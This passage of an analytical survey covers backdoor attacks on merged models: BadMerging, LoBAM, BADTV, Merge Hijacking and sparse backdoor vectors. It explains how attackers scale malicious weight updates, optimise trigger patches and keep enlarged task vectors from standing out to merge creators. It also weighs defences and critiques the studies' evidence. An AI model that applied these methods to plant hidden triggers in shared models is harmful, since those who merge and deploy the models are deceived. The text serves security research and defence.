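The backdoors for cars, aerial scenes and textures clearly survived, since backdooring the constituent raised success by around 50 points or more. The evidence for EuroSAT is much weaker, because its trigger worked on at least 83 percent of images even when its own constituent was clean, and which of the other constituents had backdoors made little difference.

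Yang and colleagues explain the high success rates on clean tasks as "backdoor transfer", in which harmful weight changes from a backdoored constituent affect the tasks of clean ones. Results on the two digit-recognition tasks, MNIST and SVHN, support this. The SVHN trigger worked on 72 or 73 percent of images when the MNIST constituent was clean, and on 89 percent when it was backdoored. Backdooring the SVHN constituent raised the success rate on MNIST from about 36 percent to 61 percent. For EuroSAT, a simpler explanation is that averaging weakened the classifier, which may have made it easier to fool. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 99 percent to about 84 percent.

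### Why the results disagree

The merging coefficient can't explain the disagreement. A smaller coefficient should weaken a backdoor more, yet TrojViT backdoors survived at one sixth while BadNets failed at 0.3. Both groups merged six models. Yang and colleagues usually backdoored two of them rather than one, but this doesn't seem to matter much, since the texture backdoor reached 72 percent as the only backdoor in the merge and 74 percent with a second one.

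The remaining difference is the attack itself. For most tasks, Yang and colleagues used a trigger made of nine patches, each 16 pixels on a side. These cover 4.6 percent of a standard 224-by-224 image, compared with 1 percent in the test by Zhang and colleagues. For five of the six tasks, the triggers also fooled the clean models at least 20 percent of the time, so the backdoor often had a smaller lead to overcome. In the toy example, suppose a better trigger reduces the true class's initial lead from 4 points to 1, while the backdoored model on its own still favours the target by 6. The target's lead after merging becomes $-1 + 7\lambda$, which is now positive under task arithmetic and just positive in an average of six models.

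The car results don't fit this explanation as well, since the trigger hardly affected the clean car model and the backdoor still survived on half the images. TrojViT may have changed the car model's weights more. The backdoored car model's accuracy was 64 percent, compared with 78 percent for the clean one, a loss that a careful merge creator might notice. Neither group varied the trigger and the size of the weight change separately for these ordinary attacks, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

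Dilution still weakened the TrojViT backdoors. In the experiment with a single backdoored model, attack success on textures was 88 percent under task arithmetic and 72 percent under averaging, which uses a smaller coefficient. With a larger visual encoder, AdaMerging with separate coefficients for each layer reduced the success of the aerial-scene attack from 94 percent to 2 percent. Adding clean models for the compromised tasks also lowered attack success, as Arora and colleagues would predict. Average success over all six tasks was 30 percent with the extra models, compared with 37 to 54 percent for standard merges without them.

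Pawlak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of trigger. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern that has no particular effect on the base model, so an attacker has to train a model to respond to it. An inherent trigger is a patch the attacker optimises to fool the base model itself. They found that in merges made entirely of clean models, injected triggers did nothing, while inherent triggers still worked. Since every model in a merge starts from the base model, the base model's weaknesses can carry over even if the backdoor vector is heavily diluted.

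Pawlak and colleagues then averaged one backdoored model with nine clean ones for the same task, so that $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0.1$. BadNets, which uses an injected trigger, succeeded on 0.2 percent of CIFAR100 images and 0.3 percent of ImageNet100 images. BadMerging, which uses an inherent trigger, succeeded on 27 percent and 84 percent, respectively. They did not include TrojViT in this comparison, but its effect on clean models suggests that many of its triggers behave more like inherent ones.

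"Ordinary backdoor" therefore covers attacks with very different chances of surviving. A small, arbitrary patch added by poisoning the training data will probably fade in a merge of six or more models. A larger or optimised trigger may survive, even if its designer never considered merging. Attackers can also strengthen injected triggers. Pawlak and colleagues added several backdoor vectors together and kept only the weights on which their signs agreed. This raised the success of BadNets in the ten-model merge to 12 percent on CIFAR100 and 29 percent on ImageNet100, although the results varied widely between runs.

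## Enlarging the malicious weight update

Merging scales the backdoor vector $b$ down, so an attacker can compensate by scaling it up first. The attacker trains both the backdoored model and its clean counterpart, adds a multiple of $b$ to the clean one and uploads the result, which has the task vector

$$\tau_{\text{upload}} = \tau_{\text{clean}} + k\,b.$$

An enlargement factor of $k = 1$ gives the ordinary backdoored model. If the merge creator fixes the coefficients in advance, the merged model is the clean merge plus $\lambda_{\text{adv}}\,k\,b$, so a large enough $k$ can offset any dilution.

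In the toy example, an ordinary backdoor gave the target class a lead of $-4 + 10\lambda$. If the backdoor vector accounts for all of the change, enlarging it turns the lead into

$$-4 + 10k\lambda,$$

and the trigger works whenever $k\lambda$ exceeds 0.4. Under task arithmetic with $\lambda = 0.3$, the attacker needs $k$ above 1.33. In an average of eight models, $k$ has to exceed 3.2. The attacker doesn't know which of these the merge creator will use, and so has a reason to choose a factor large enough for the more diluted merge.

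The drawback is that the uploaded model contains the undiluted backdoor. With $k = 3.2$, an average of eight models contains $0.4\,b$, but the merge creator tests an uploaded model that contains $3.2\,b$. Enlargement can therefore make the attack easier to detect unless $b$ affects only triggered inputs.

### Adding and subtracting backdoor vectors

Pawlak and colleagues' experiments on clean fine-tuned models suggest that $b$ comes close to this. Adding larger multiples of $b$ raised attack success sharply and hardly changed accuracy. Subtracting a backdoor vector weakens the attack, and one proposed defence is based on this effect.

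A backdoor vector can also strengthen a different backdoor. When Pawlak and colleagues added a second backdoor vector to a model that already contained one, the first trigger worked more often. The effect was strong when the two attacks differed only in their random seed or patch position, and weaker when they had different target classes or tasks. A vector from a BadNets attack strengthened BadMerging, but not the reverse.

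### LoBAM

*LoBAM* enlarges the malicious weight update so that the attack still works for attackers who have only enough resources for LoRA. The paper first tested BadMerging with a fully fine-tuned malicious model, and the attack succeeded on 98.6 percent of triggered images for an on-task target and 98.3 percent for an off-task one. With LoRA at rank 8, the success rates fell to 57.3 and 35.3 percent.

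The paper's hypothesis is that LoRA changes the weights too little. The malicious model's distance from the base model, measured as the length of the task vector $\lVert\tau\rVert$, was 129 in the on-task case and 172 in the off-task case after full fine-tuning, but only 5.3 and 6.5 after rank-8 LoRA. A shorter task vector corresponds to replacing the 10 in the toy example with a smaller number. But length can't be the whole explanation. The rank-8 update was about 24 times shorter in the on-task case, and multiplying it by about 3.5 was enough to restore the attack, so much of the distance covered by full fine-tuning was probably irrelevant to the backdoor.

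The attack fine-tunes a malicious and a benign model with LoRA and combines them as

$$\theta_{\text{upload}} = \theta_{\text{benign}} + k\,(\theta_{\text{malicious}} - \theta_{\text{benign}}),$$

which is the formula at the start of this section. (The paper writes $\lambda$ for the factor.) The justification comes from an earlier finding that after malicious fine-tuning, some layers mainly serve the attack and others mainly serve the useful task. If so, the subtraction should cancel the useful part and leave the backdoor.

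*LoBAM* describes searching between 4 and 10 for a value of $k$ that keeps the size of the uploaded weights within a certain range, but the published procedure doesn't seem to check that range. It compares each candidate's size only with the previous candidate's. If the size grows steadily with $k$, the search always ends near 6, whatever the two models are.

The main experiments merged one malicious model with five benign ones. All six used ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP encoder than the ViT-B/32 in the tests of ordinary backdoors. The benign contributors trained all their encoder weights, while the attacker used LoRA. The table gives the range of attack success rates, in percent, across three sets of six tasks.

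| Attack, with LoRA | Target | Averaging, task arithmetic and TIES | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | On-task | 40–66 | 10–36 |
| LoBAM | On-task | 96–100 | 74–86 |
| BadMerging | Off-task | 32–56 | 16–36 |
| LoBAM | Off-task | 95–100 | 71–90 |

BadNets and Dynamic Backdoor never exceeded 4 percent in the same tests. Under task arithmetic, success levelled off at a factor of about 3.5 for on-task attacks and 4.5 for off-task ones. Adding more models made little difference, and the lowest success rate with eight models was 92 percent. LoBAM has since become a standard test for defences. For example, *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) uses it with a factor of 4 to represent attackers with few resources.

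These experiments start from a BadMerging model, which already has some success without enlargement, so they don't show whether the same factors would make an ordinary backdoor such as BadNets survive merging.

### Does the subtraction isolate the backdoor?

*LoBAM* compares its formula with a simpler one, $\theta_{\text{upload}} = k\,\theta_{\text{malicious}}$, which succeeded on less than 1 percent of images when $k$ was above 2. The paper concludes that enlargement works only if it targets the malicious weights. But the simpler formula also multiplies the base model's weights, and a network with all its weights tripled is unlikely to do anything useful, with or without a trigger. A fairer comparison would enlarge only the malicious task vector, giving $\theta_{\text{base}} + k\,\tau_{\text{adv}}$.

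The paper's figures for how far the uploaded model lies from the base model are more informative. For an enlarged task vector, the squared distance is

$$\lVert \tau_{\text{clean}} + k\,b \rVert^2 = \lVert\tau_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2 + 2k\,\langle \tau_{\text{clean}}, b\rangle + k^2\,\lVert b\rVert^2.$$

The reported distances for factors between 4 and 15 fit this curve almost perfectly if $\tau_{\text{clean}}$ has length about 12, $b$ has length about 11, and their cosine similarity is about −0.9. The fit also gives a distance of about 5 for the malicious model before enlargement, which agrees with the 5.3 reported separately.

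A cosine of −0.9 means that $b$ points almost directly away from what the clean model learned. This is probably because the clean model moved more than twice as far from the base model as the malicious one did, so subtracting it leaves a vector that mostly undoes the useful training, with the backdoor mixed in. At a factor of 4, the uploaded model is about two and a half times as far from the base model as the clean model is, and in the wrong direction. This suggests that the uploaded model would be bad at its own task, although the calculation assumes that all the distances come from the same pair of models, and weights can change a lot without changing a model's behaviour as much. The main text of *LoBAM* reports only attack success, so it doesn't show how well the uploaded model performs its task.

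An attacker could reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by training the two models as similarly as possible. Two fine-tuning runs never produce exactly the same weights, and $k$ multiplies every difference between them, including those unrelated to the trigger.

### Sparse backdoor vectors

Pawlak and colleagues try to remove these accidental differences. Their algorithm compares one backdoored model with $n$ clean models for the same task and adds up the differences:

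$$s = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\tau_{\text{adv}} - \tau_{\text{clean}}^{(t)}\big).$$

It then keeps an entry of $s$ only if all $n$ differences have the same sign for that weight, meaning that the weight's value in the backdoored model is higher than in all the clean models or lower than in all of them. It sets the other entries to zero. The attacker adds the resulting sparse backdoor vector to a clean model as before.

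The reasoning is that a weight that matters to the backdoor should differ from its clean value in a consistent direction, while random variation between training runs should be in no particular direction. But the test is quite lenient. With five clean models, a weight unrelated to the backdoor would still have a one in three chance of passing, since each of the six models is equally likely to have the highest or lowest value.

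The table shows BadMerging's attack success rate (%) when one backdoored model is merged with nine clean ones for the same task and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Number of differences combined | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary backdoor vector) | 27 | 84 |
| 2 | 55 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 80 | 99.7 |
| 4 | 92 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 97 | 99.99 |

In the five-difference case, the merged model's accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the clean merge. The method also works on plain BadNets, and works far better when the malicious update is diluted less than in the ten-model merges described earlier. In a merge of six different tasks with $\lambda = 0.2$, it raised BadNets' success rate from 2 percent to 100 percent on CIFAR100 and from 0.7 percent to 100 percent on ImageNet100, but the merged model's accuracy fell from about 67 percent to between 65 and 66 percent.

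It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right weights. Adding up $n$ differences gives $n$ times the difference between the backdoored model and the average clean one, so before it removes any weights, the method is the same as enlargement with $k = n$. Two comparisons by Pawlak and colleagues help separate the effects. Averaging the five differences instead of adding them, which avoids any enlargement, gave a 28 percent success rate on CIFAR100. Keeping as many entries of the sum as the sign test does, but choosing them at random, gave 36 percent. The sign test therefore picks better entries than chance does. But if it keeps about a third of them, random selection retains only about $5/3$ of an ordinary backdoor vector, so this comparison doesn't show that the test improves on simple enlargement. Showing that would require a comparison with the whole sum, or with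 a single backdoor vector multiplied by five.

### Backdoors that survive subtraction

A related attack addresses task vector subtraction, which people sometimes use to make a model worse at something, for example to remove an unwanted ability. Subtracting a malicious task vector also reverses its backdoor, and enlarging the vector by any positive factor can't prevent that.

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *BADTV*, put two backdoors into one task vector. They train one model on both clean and triggered examples, and a second only on examples with a different trigger. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two resulting task vectors, the attacker publishes

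$$\tau = \alpha_1\,\tau_1 - \alpha_2\,\tau_2.$$

Adding this vector activates the first backdoor, while subtracting it gives $-\alpha_1\tau_1 + \alpha_2\tau_2$, which activates the second. The second model was trained on no clean examples, so it contains little of the useful task. Adding the combined vector therefore still teaches the task, and subtracting it still removes the task.

In a test with road signs and BadNets triggers, the attack succeeded almost 100 percent of the time after either addition or subtraction. Accuracy on clean signs was 98 percent after addition and 6 percent after subtraction, as the user would expect. In tests on five language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the attack succeeded more than 92 percent of the time after either operation.

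Enlarging the update is a distinct mechanism, but it doesn't solve dilution. Hsu and colleagues optimised the multipliers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ for a range of merging coefficients and got values between 1 and 1.8. Setting both to 1 worked almost as well in the road-sign test, so enlargement contributed little. When the victim's model already contained three benign tasks, the success rate with BadNets fell to 14 percent in one setting, and a larger trigger raised it only to 50 percent. With seven benign tasks, the success rate dropped considerably in most settings.

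### The cost in accuracy

The clearest evidence of the drawbacks of enlargement comes from language models. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan and colleagues adapted LoBAM to three language models to compare it with their own attack. They used task arithmetic to merge three constituents. The attacker's constituent handled MRPC, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The other two judged whether a passage answers a question and whether a tweet contains hate speech. The table gives results on MRPC, in percent.

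| Base model | Factor | Accuracy of LoBAM model alone | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy of clean merge | Attack success after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 6 | 54.6 | 77.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.5 | 0 | 50.6 | 77.8 | 100 |
| Qwen-7B | 2 | 69.2 | 68.2 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.5 | 17.8 | 61.4 | 79.2 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 47 | 65.8 | 77.6 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.5 | 0 | 60.2 | 77.6 | 100 |

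Enlarging the malicious update did not give the attacker a good result on Llama-3-8B. Scaling it by a factor of 2 reduced accuracy by 23 points and hardly made the trigger more effective. A factor of 3.5 made the trigger work every time but left the merged model barely better than guessing on a question with two possible answers. Accuracy also fell on other people's tasks, dropping from 85.8 to 60.8 percent on hate speech detection.

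The uploaded models performed even worse than the merged ones, except on Qwen-7B with a factor of 2. This is expected if merging dilutes the damage along with the backdoor. An accuracy of 0 percent on a two-way question is far below chance, so the model was presumably giving neither of the permitted answers. Any merge creator who tried such a model on its advertised task would reject it immediately.

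The best factor also varies between models. A factor of 2 was nearly useless on Llama-3-8B. It was fairly effective on Mistral-7B but lowered MRPC accuracy by 12 points. Trial merges could help an attacker find a suitable factor for a particular base model, but these figures suggest that even the best choice would be noticeable.

Yuan and colleagues had a reason to make LoBAM look bad, and they applied an attack designed for image encoders to a very different kind of model, so their results don't prove that LoBAM damages image classifiers as much. However, the test of LoBAM in *RogueMerge* also produced a constituent that did worse than the base model, and both results fit the calculation above, in which the enlarged vector undoes useful training. Merge Hijacking also enlarges a backdoor vector, but it then fine-tunes the model again to recover its accuracy.

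The sparse backdoor vectors seem to avoid most of this damage, judging by the accuracy of the merged models. The ten-model merges were an easier test, though, because nine clean models for the same task could compensate for damage to the tenth.

### A longer task vector is easier to notice

A merge creator doesn't need to know the trigger to measure the length of a task vector. If $b$ is perpendicular to $\tau_{\text{clean}}$, the uploaded vector has length

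$$\sqrt{\lVert\tau_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2 + k^2\,\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose $b$ is half as long as $\tau_{\text{clean}}$. An ordinary backdoor then makes the task vector only 12 percent longer, which could easily be normal variation. With $k = 3.5$, the task vector becomes twice as long. Anyone who compares several models for the same task could spot the outlier. They could then shrink it to a normal length before merging, which reverses part of the enlargement. Backdoors that don't depend on enlargement can escape this check. On road signs, Hsu and colleagues measured a length of 329 for a clean task vector and between 327 and 329 for two malicious ones.

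*LoBAM* acknowledges that a very large factor would make the attack detectable. Its benign models were at a distance of 62 from the base model. The malicious model's distance was 35 with a factor of 4, 57 with a factor of 6 and 102 with a factor of 10, so the attacker can use a factor of up to about 6 without the model standing out.

That comparison assumes that the benign contributors trained all their weights. The fit above puts a clean LoRA model at a distance of about 12. With a factor of 4, the malicious model is about three times as far away, and with a factor of 6 it is nearly five times as far. The attacker could claim to have used full fine-tuning, but the update's low rank would be inconsistent with that claim. Each layer's change is a combination of two rank-8 matrices, so its rank is at most 16, and multiplying it by $k$ makes it larger without raising its rank.

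## Triggers that work at any merging coefficient

Enlarging the malicious update increases the 10 in the toy formula $-4 + 10\lambda$, but it can make the uploaded model stand out. An attacker can instead raise the −4, which is the target class's lead when the malicious model contributes nothing. That lead depends only on the trigger and on models the attacker didn't train. A good enough trigger makes it positive, so the backdoor no longer needs a minimum $\lambda$ to work.

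Suppose the attacker finds a patch that gives the target class a lead of 2 points without any malicious constituent, and the malicious model on its own still gives it a lead of 6. The formula becomes

$$m(\lambda) = 2 + 4\lambda,$$

which is positive for every coefficient from 0 to 1, so the attacker doesn't need to guess which one the merge creator will use.

The on-task attack in *BadMerging* follows this plan in two stages. The attacker chooses a trigger that works when $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0$, then trains a model on which the same trigger works when $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$. The trigger should also work at values in between because of the interpolation property.

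### Optimising the patch

When $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0$, the merged model consists of the base model plus the other constituents' contribution $\epsilon$. The ideal trigger $t$ for target class $c$ would solve

$$\min_t \sum_{x} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\theta_{\text{base}} + \epsilon}(x \oplus t),\, c\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_\theta$ is the classifier whose visual encoder has weights $\theta$, and the sum runs over images from the target task. The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is small when the classifier strongly favours $c$. The attacker changes only the pattern on the patch, not the weights. Zhang and colleagues call the result a universal trigger because one patch has to work on every image.

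The attacker can't solve this problem exactly without knowing $\epsilon$, so they set $\epsilon$ to zero and optimise the patch on the public base model. This is a standard way to make an adversarial patch, a pattern that fools a model nobody has tampered with. The attacker calculates how each pixel in the patch affects the target class's score, adjusts the pixels to raise that score, and repeats this over many images. In an on-task attack, the images can come from the attacker's own training data.

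Ignoring $\epsilon$ weakens the attack only slightly, because a patch that fools the base model usually also fools a merge of benign models for other tasks. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the whole attack with full knowledge of the benign task vectors, its final success rate rose only from 98.14 to 100 percent.

### Training the malicious model

In the second stage, the attacker keeps the patch fixed and fine-tunes the visual encoder on the task's training data. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, the loss is

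$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\mathcal{M}_{\theta_{\text{adv}}}(x),\, y) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}(x, c, t).$$

The first term trains the model on the useful task, the backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}$ trains it to respond to the trigger, and $\alpha$ balances the two. The obvious backdoor loss is the cross-entropy between the malicious model's prediction for $x \oplus t$ and the target class. This loss covers the case $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$, assuming that the malicious task vector then dominates the merged model's response to the trigger.

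Zhang and colleagues found that this still left some triggered images that the merged model didn't put in the target class. They replaced the obvious loss with a feature-interpolation loss, which mixes two embeddings of the same triggered image:

$$F = p\,\mathcal{V}_{\text{adv}}(x \oplus t) + (1-p)\,\mathcal{V}_{\text{base}}(x \oplus t).$$

$\mathcal{V}_{\text{adv}}$ is the malicious model's visual encoder, $\mathcal{V}_{\text{base}}$ is the base model's, and $p$ is a random number between 0.1 and 1 that changes at every training step. The backdoor loss then treats the mixture $F$ as if it were the merged model's embedding and compares it with the text embeddings of the $k$ classes:

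$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big([\langle F, \mathcal{T}(c_1)\rangle, \dots, \langle F, \mathcal{T}(c_k)\rangle],\, c\big).$$

The number $p$ stands in for the unknown merging coefficient. When $p = 1$, this is the obvious loss again. When $p = 0.3$, it imitates a merge with $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0.3$, although the attacker never has to merge any weights. (The paper's pseudocode attaches $p$ to the other embedding, so the malicious share there runs from 0 to 0.9. The principle is the same.)

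### Does mixing embeddings imitate mixing weights?

The loss assumes that a model with mixed weights produces roughly the same mixture of the original models' embeddings. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) proposes this as a general property of models fine-tuned from the same base. *SyMerge* (2024) tested it with ViT-B/32, the encoder in most of the *BadMerging* experiments, by merging a scene-recognition model with each of seven models for other tasks. The merged models' embeddings pointed in very similar directions to the mixtures of the original models' embeddings for all mixing coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9. Each merge combined two benign models, so the test doesn't show how well the approximation holds for triggered images or for merges of more than two models.

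*From Parameters to Feature Space* gives a bound on the error. The proof needs only a smooth function along a straight line between two sets of weights, so we can apply it to the line from the benign merge at $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0$ to the same merge with the full malicious task vector added. If $H$ limits the curvature of the encoder's output along that line, the embedding at coefficient $\lambda$ differs from the straight-line mixture by at most

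$$\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\,H\,\lVert\tau_{\text{adv}}\rVert^2.$$

The bound is zero at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ and largest at $\lambda = 0.5$. It grows with the square of the malicious task vector's length, so doubling the length allows four times the deviation. An attacker who relies on the interpolation property therefore has reason to keep the vector short.

### Why the endpoints aren't enough

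Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an image whose embedding lies in the target class's region at $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0$ and at $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 1$, but outside it at 0.3. They attribute this to the region's curved boundary. Where the boundary bends inwards, a path between two points inside the region can leave it and re-enter.

However, a CLIP-type classifier doesn't have curved boundaries in its embedding space. The target class's lead over another class $c_i$ is $\langle F, \mathcal{T}(c) - \mathcal{T}(c_i)\rangle$, and for a mixed embedding this equals

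$$p\,\langle \mathcal{V}_{\text{adv}}, \mathcal{T}(c) - \mathcal{T}(c_i)\rangle + (1-p)\,\langle \mathcal{V}_{\text{base}}, \mathcal{T}(c) - \mathcal{T}(c_i)\rangle,$$

where both encoders receive the triggered image. If the target leads at both ends, it leads in every mixture. What curves must be the path that the real embedding takes as the coefficient changes, because the encoder is non-linear in its weights. Measured along the coefficients, the boundary then looks curved, and a trigger that works at both ends can fail between them.

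A loss made from straight-line mixtures probably helps because it forces the malicious model to give the target a much larger lead. Suppose the patch narrowly fails on the base model for one image, so that the target trails by 1 point. With $p = 0.1$, the mixture favours the target only if the malicious model gives it a lead of more than 9 points. The obvious loss would be close to zero long before that, so further training would do little to increase the lead. With the extra lead, the trigger can still work when the path isn't straight and on images where the patch doesn't fool the base model.

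The feature-interpolation loss beat the obvious loss with all three CLIP encoders that Zhang and colleagues tested, and by the widest margin with ViT-L/14, the largest encoder. The choice of loss barely affected clean accuracy.

### What each part contributes

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the attack to see which ones mattered. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR100 in percent. Each merge combines a CIFAR100 model with the same five benign models for other tasks. The rows differ in the CIFAR100 model and the trigger.

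| CIFAR100 model in the merge | Trigger | Task arithmetic | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Optimised patch | 96.44 | 95.88 | 97.16 |
| Clean | Optimised patch | 18.2 | 42.17 | 23.22 |
| Malicious, interpolation loss | Arbitrary patch | 21.76 | 2.9 | 7.85 |
| Malicious, interpolation loss | Optimised patch | 98.14 | 96.71 | 99.48 |

Neither the optimised patch nor the interpolation loss achieves much on its own. With an arbitrary patch, the interpolation loss raised the success rate under task arithmetic to about 22 percent, compared with 5 percent for BadNets. On most images, the target class scores too low with such a patch for the larger malicious lead to make up the difference. Results were similar on ImageNet100, where the optimised patch with a clean model succeeded 34 percent of the time, the interpolation loss with an arbitrary patch 6 percent, and the full attack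 99.98 percent.

The first two rows of the table are the most informative. The patch works almost perfectly when nobody contributes a CIFAR100 model, but an honest CIFAR100 model stops it on most images. On its own, the honest model is almost immune, misclassifying only 0.45 percent of triggered images as the target. In the toy example, we could say that the patch starts with a lead of 2 and that the true class leads by 8 on the honest model alone, which gives

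$$m(\lambda) = 2 - 10\lambda.$$

The patch then fails under task arithmetic, where $\lambda = 0.3$, but would still work if the honest model's coefficient were below 0.2. Merging dilutes the honest model's resistance just as it dilutes an ordinary backdoor. This fits the higher figure for RegMean. Zhang and colleagues attribute that figure to RegMean's merged models staying closer to the base model.

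The malicious model therefore adds a response to the trigger and also gives the merge creator the CIFAR100 skill they wanted without the resistance that normally comes with it. The merged model's average accuracy over the six tasks was 76.39 percent, compared with 76.51 percent for the clean merge. On CIFAR100 alone it was 74.55 percent, compared with 75 percent, a difference that would give a merge creator no reason for suspicion.

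### Backdoor or adversarial patch?

If a patch already fools the base model, the attack may have little to do with merging. Pawlak and colleagues argue that the main vulnerability is the attacker's access to the base model's weights, which lets the attacker find the inherent triggers described earlier. When they merged only clean models for different tasks, these triggers didn't weaken as they added more models.

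Pawlak and colleagues also find signs that attacks with inherent triggers resemble each other. On ImageNet100, the backdoor vectors from different BadMerging attacks had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.54 between ordinary task vectors for that dataset and 0.47 between backdoor vectors from BadNets attacks. They conclude that inherent triggers share a common structure. However, subtracting the same clean model from two equally long, equally related task vectors is enough to produce a similarity of 0.5, so the gap between the two attacks is better evidence than either value alone.

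The ablation supports the objection only in part. Under task arithmetic, the malicious constituent raises attack success by less than 2 points over a merge with no CIFAR100 model, so the patch accounts for nearly all of the success. It raises success by 80 points over a merge with an honest CIFAR100 model, which is the more relevant comparison for a merge creator who wants the CIFAR100 skill and has to choose someone's model to provide it. Under RegMean the gain is smaller, about 55 points, because the patch retains more of its effect there.

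The LoRA experiments in *LoBAM* also suggest that the malicious training matters, because switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA wouldn't have weakened the attack so much if the attack depended only on the patch.

A merge creator who excludes every malicious model prevents the full attack, but the patch may still work. The risk is greatest for tasks that none of the merged models was fine-tuned on. The merged model can still perform these tasks because CLIP accepts any list of class names.

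The objection also undermines Zhang and colleagues' proposal to use such backdoors benignly, as watermarks. A developer would plant one in their own model, then try the trigger on other people's merged models to see whether they contain the developer's work. A patch that succeeds on 96 percent of images even when the merged model doesn't include the developer's would lead to false accusations. An arbitrary patch would be better evidence of copying, if the developer could make its backdoor survive the merge.

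### Other merges and other encoders

Pawlak and colleagues repeated the attack in merges of six tasks, using $\lambda = 0.2$ and averaging over five target classes. It succeeded on 99.92 percent of triggered CIFAR100 images and 99.89 percent of triggered ImageNet100 images, and the merged models were as accurate as clean ones. The test isn't fully independent because their code builds on the original attack's code, but it shows that the result doesn't depend on one target class or one coefficient. An ordinary backdoor would succeed less often at the smaller coefficient. This one didn't, which makes sense if the patch already works at $\lambda = 0$.

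Adding more tasks weakens the attack somewhat. In the original experiments, its success rate fell from 100 percent with two tasks to 92.52 percent with eight, and most of the drop came after the sixth task. This is probably because each additional benign task vector moves the merged model further from the base model, so the patch fits it less well. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the drop to interference from the benign tasks. Dilution can't explain it, since the malicious model's coefficient stayed the same.

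Other changes had less effect. Success stayed between 96 and 99.5 percent for three different sets of six tasks, and between 98 and 100 percent for three target classes from CIFAR100. It was 99.96 percent on MetaCLIP, a CLIP-like model with different pretraining. The attacker can also replace the visible patch with an invisible perturbation. This succeeded on 94.5 percent of images under task arithmetic, compared with 13.5 percent for the best of three older attacks with invisible triggers. One malicious model can hold several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. Increasing the number of backdoors from 5 to 15, some of them aimed at other contributors' tasks, lowered average success only from 98.8 to 96.5 percent.

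Zhang and colleagues write that success falls by around 8 to 10 percent with ViT-L/14, but their on-task results show smaller drops. Success fell by 3.6 points, to 94.53 percent, under task arithmetic and stayed above 98 percent under the other four merging methods they tested. The larger drops occurred in attacks on other contributors' tasks.

### Merging models for the same task

The attack needs a different starting point when all the constituents perform the same task, for example when a merge creator averages several CIFAR100 models to get a better one. At $\lambda_{\text{adv}} = 0$, the merged model is an average of benign CIFAR100 models, which resist a patch optimised on the base model. In the toy example, the target class would start 8 points behind, and giving the malicious model a one-tenth share would barely help.

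Zhang and colleagues have the attacker first fine-tune a clean model for the task. This model replaces the base model in both the patch search and the feature-interpolation loss. It is a reasonable substitute because models fine-tuned for the same task have similar weights. In their tests, the attack's success rate declined as more models were averaged but stayed above 90 percent.

Pawlak and colleagues got much weaker results in the same scenario. With one malicious model and five clean ones, BadMerging succeeded on 97 percent of ImageNet100 images but only 35 percent of CIFAR100 images. With nine clean models, these rates fell to 84 and 27 percent.

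The difference may depend on which model was used to optimise the patch. Pawlak and colleagues define inherent triggers as patches optimised on the base model, and if they made these patches that way, clean CIFAR100 models should resist them. This doesn't explain the high success on ImageNet100 very well, because in the original ablation a patch optimised on the base model worked on a clean ImageNet100 model for only 6 percent of images.

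The target classes may also matter. For CIFAR100, Pawlak and colleagues used beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, which are similar enough that a classifier might confuse a patch aimed at one with another. The standard deviation of their six-model result was 15 percentage points, so a result from a single favourable class could be misleading. But the same five classes caused no difficulty when the merge combined different tasks.

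The attack did even worse in same-task merges with other encoders. When Pawlak and colleagues averaged ten models based on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the attack succeeded on 11 percent of CIFAR100 images and 4 percent of ImageNet100 images. With ViT-L/14, it succeeded on 0.1 and 0.3 percent of images, respectively, about the same as BadNets.

They suspect the trigger's size is responsible. ViT-L/14 divides an image into squares 14 pixels wide, so their 22-pixel patch spreads over several, while ViT-B/32's squares are large enough to contain it. This probably isn't the full explanation. ViT-B/16 uses squares only 16 pixels wide, yet the original attack succeeded on 99 percent of images when Zhang and colleagues merged ViT-B/16 models for different tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest the attack is less effective on ViT-L/14 because that model has about three times as many parameters.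 Neither group tested these explanations separately.

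## Attacks on classes contributed by other models

Zhang and colleagues give a road-sign example in *BadMerging*. The attacker contributes a CIFAR100 model and targets "stop sign", a class that isn't in CIFAR100 and comes from another contributor's model.

Such an off-task attack would be very difficult with a conventional classifier. "Stop sign" would be one row of weights in the final layer of the road-sign model, and without access to that row the attacker couldn't tell which embeddings would be classified as stop signs.

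### Aiming at a class by its name

CLIP-type classifiers remove this obstacle, because the frozen text encoder $\mathcal{T}$ gives "stop sign" the same embedding in the public base model as in the merged model. If $c$ is the target class, the attack succeeds on a road-sign image $x$ when

$$\langle \mathcal{V}_{\text{merged}}(x \oplus t),\; \mathcal{T}(c) - \mathcal{T}(c_i)\rangle > 0$$

for every other class $c_i$ in the road-sign task. The attacker knows $\mathcal{T}(c)$, but not the other class names or the images.

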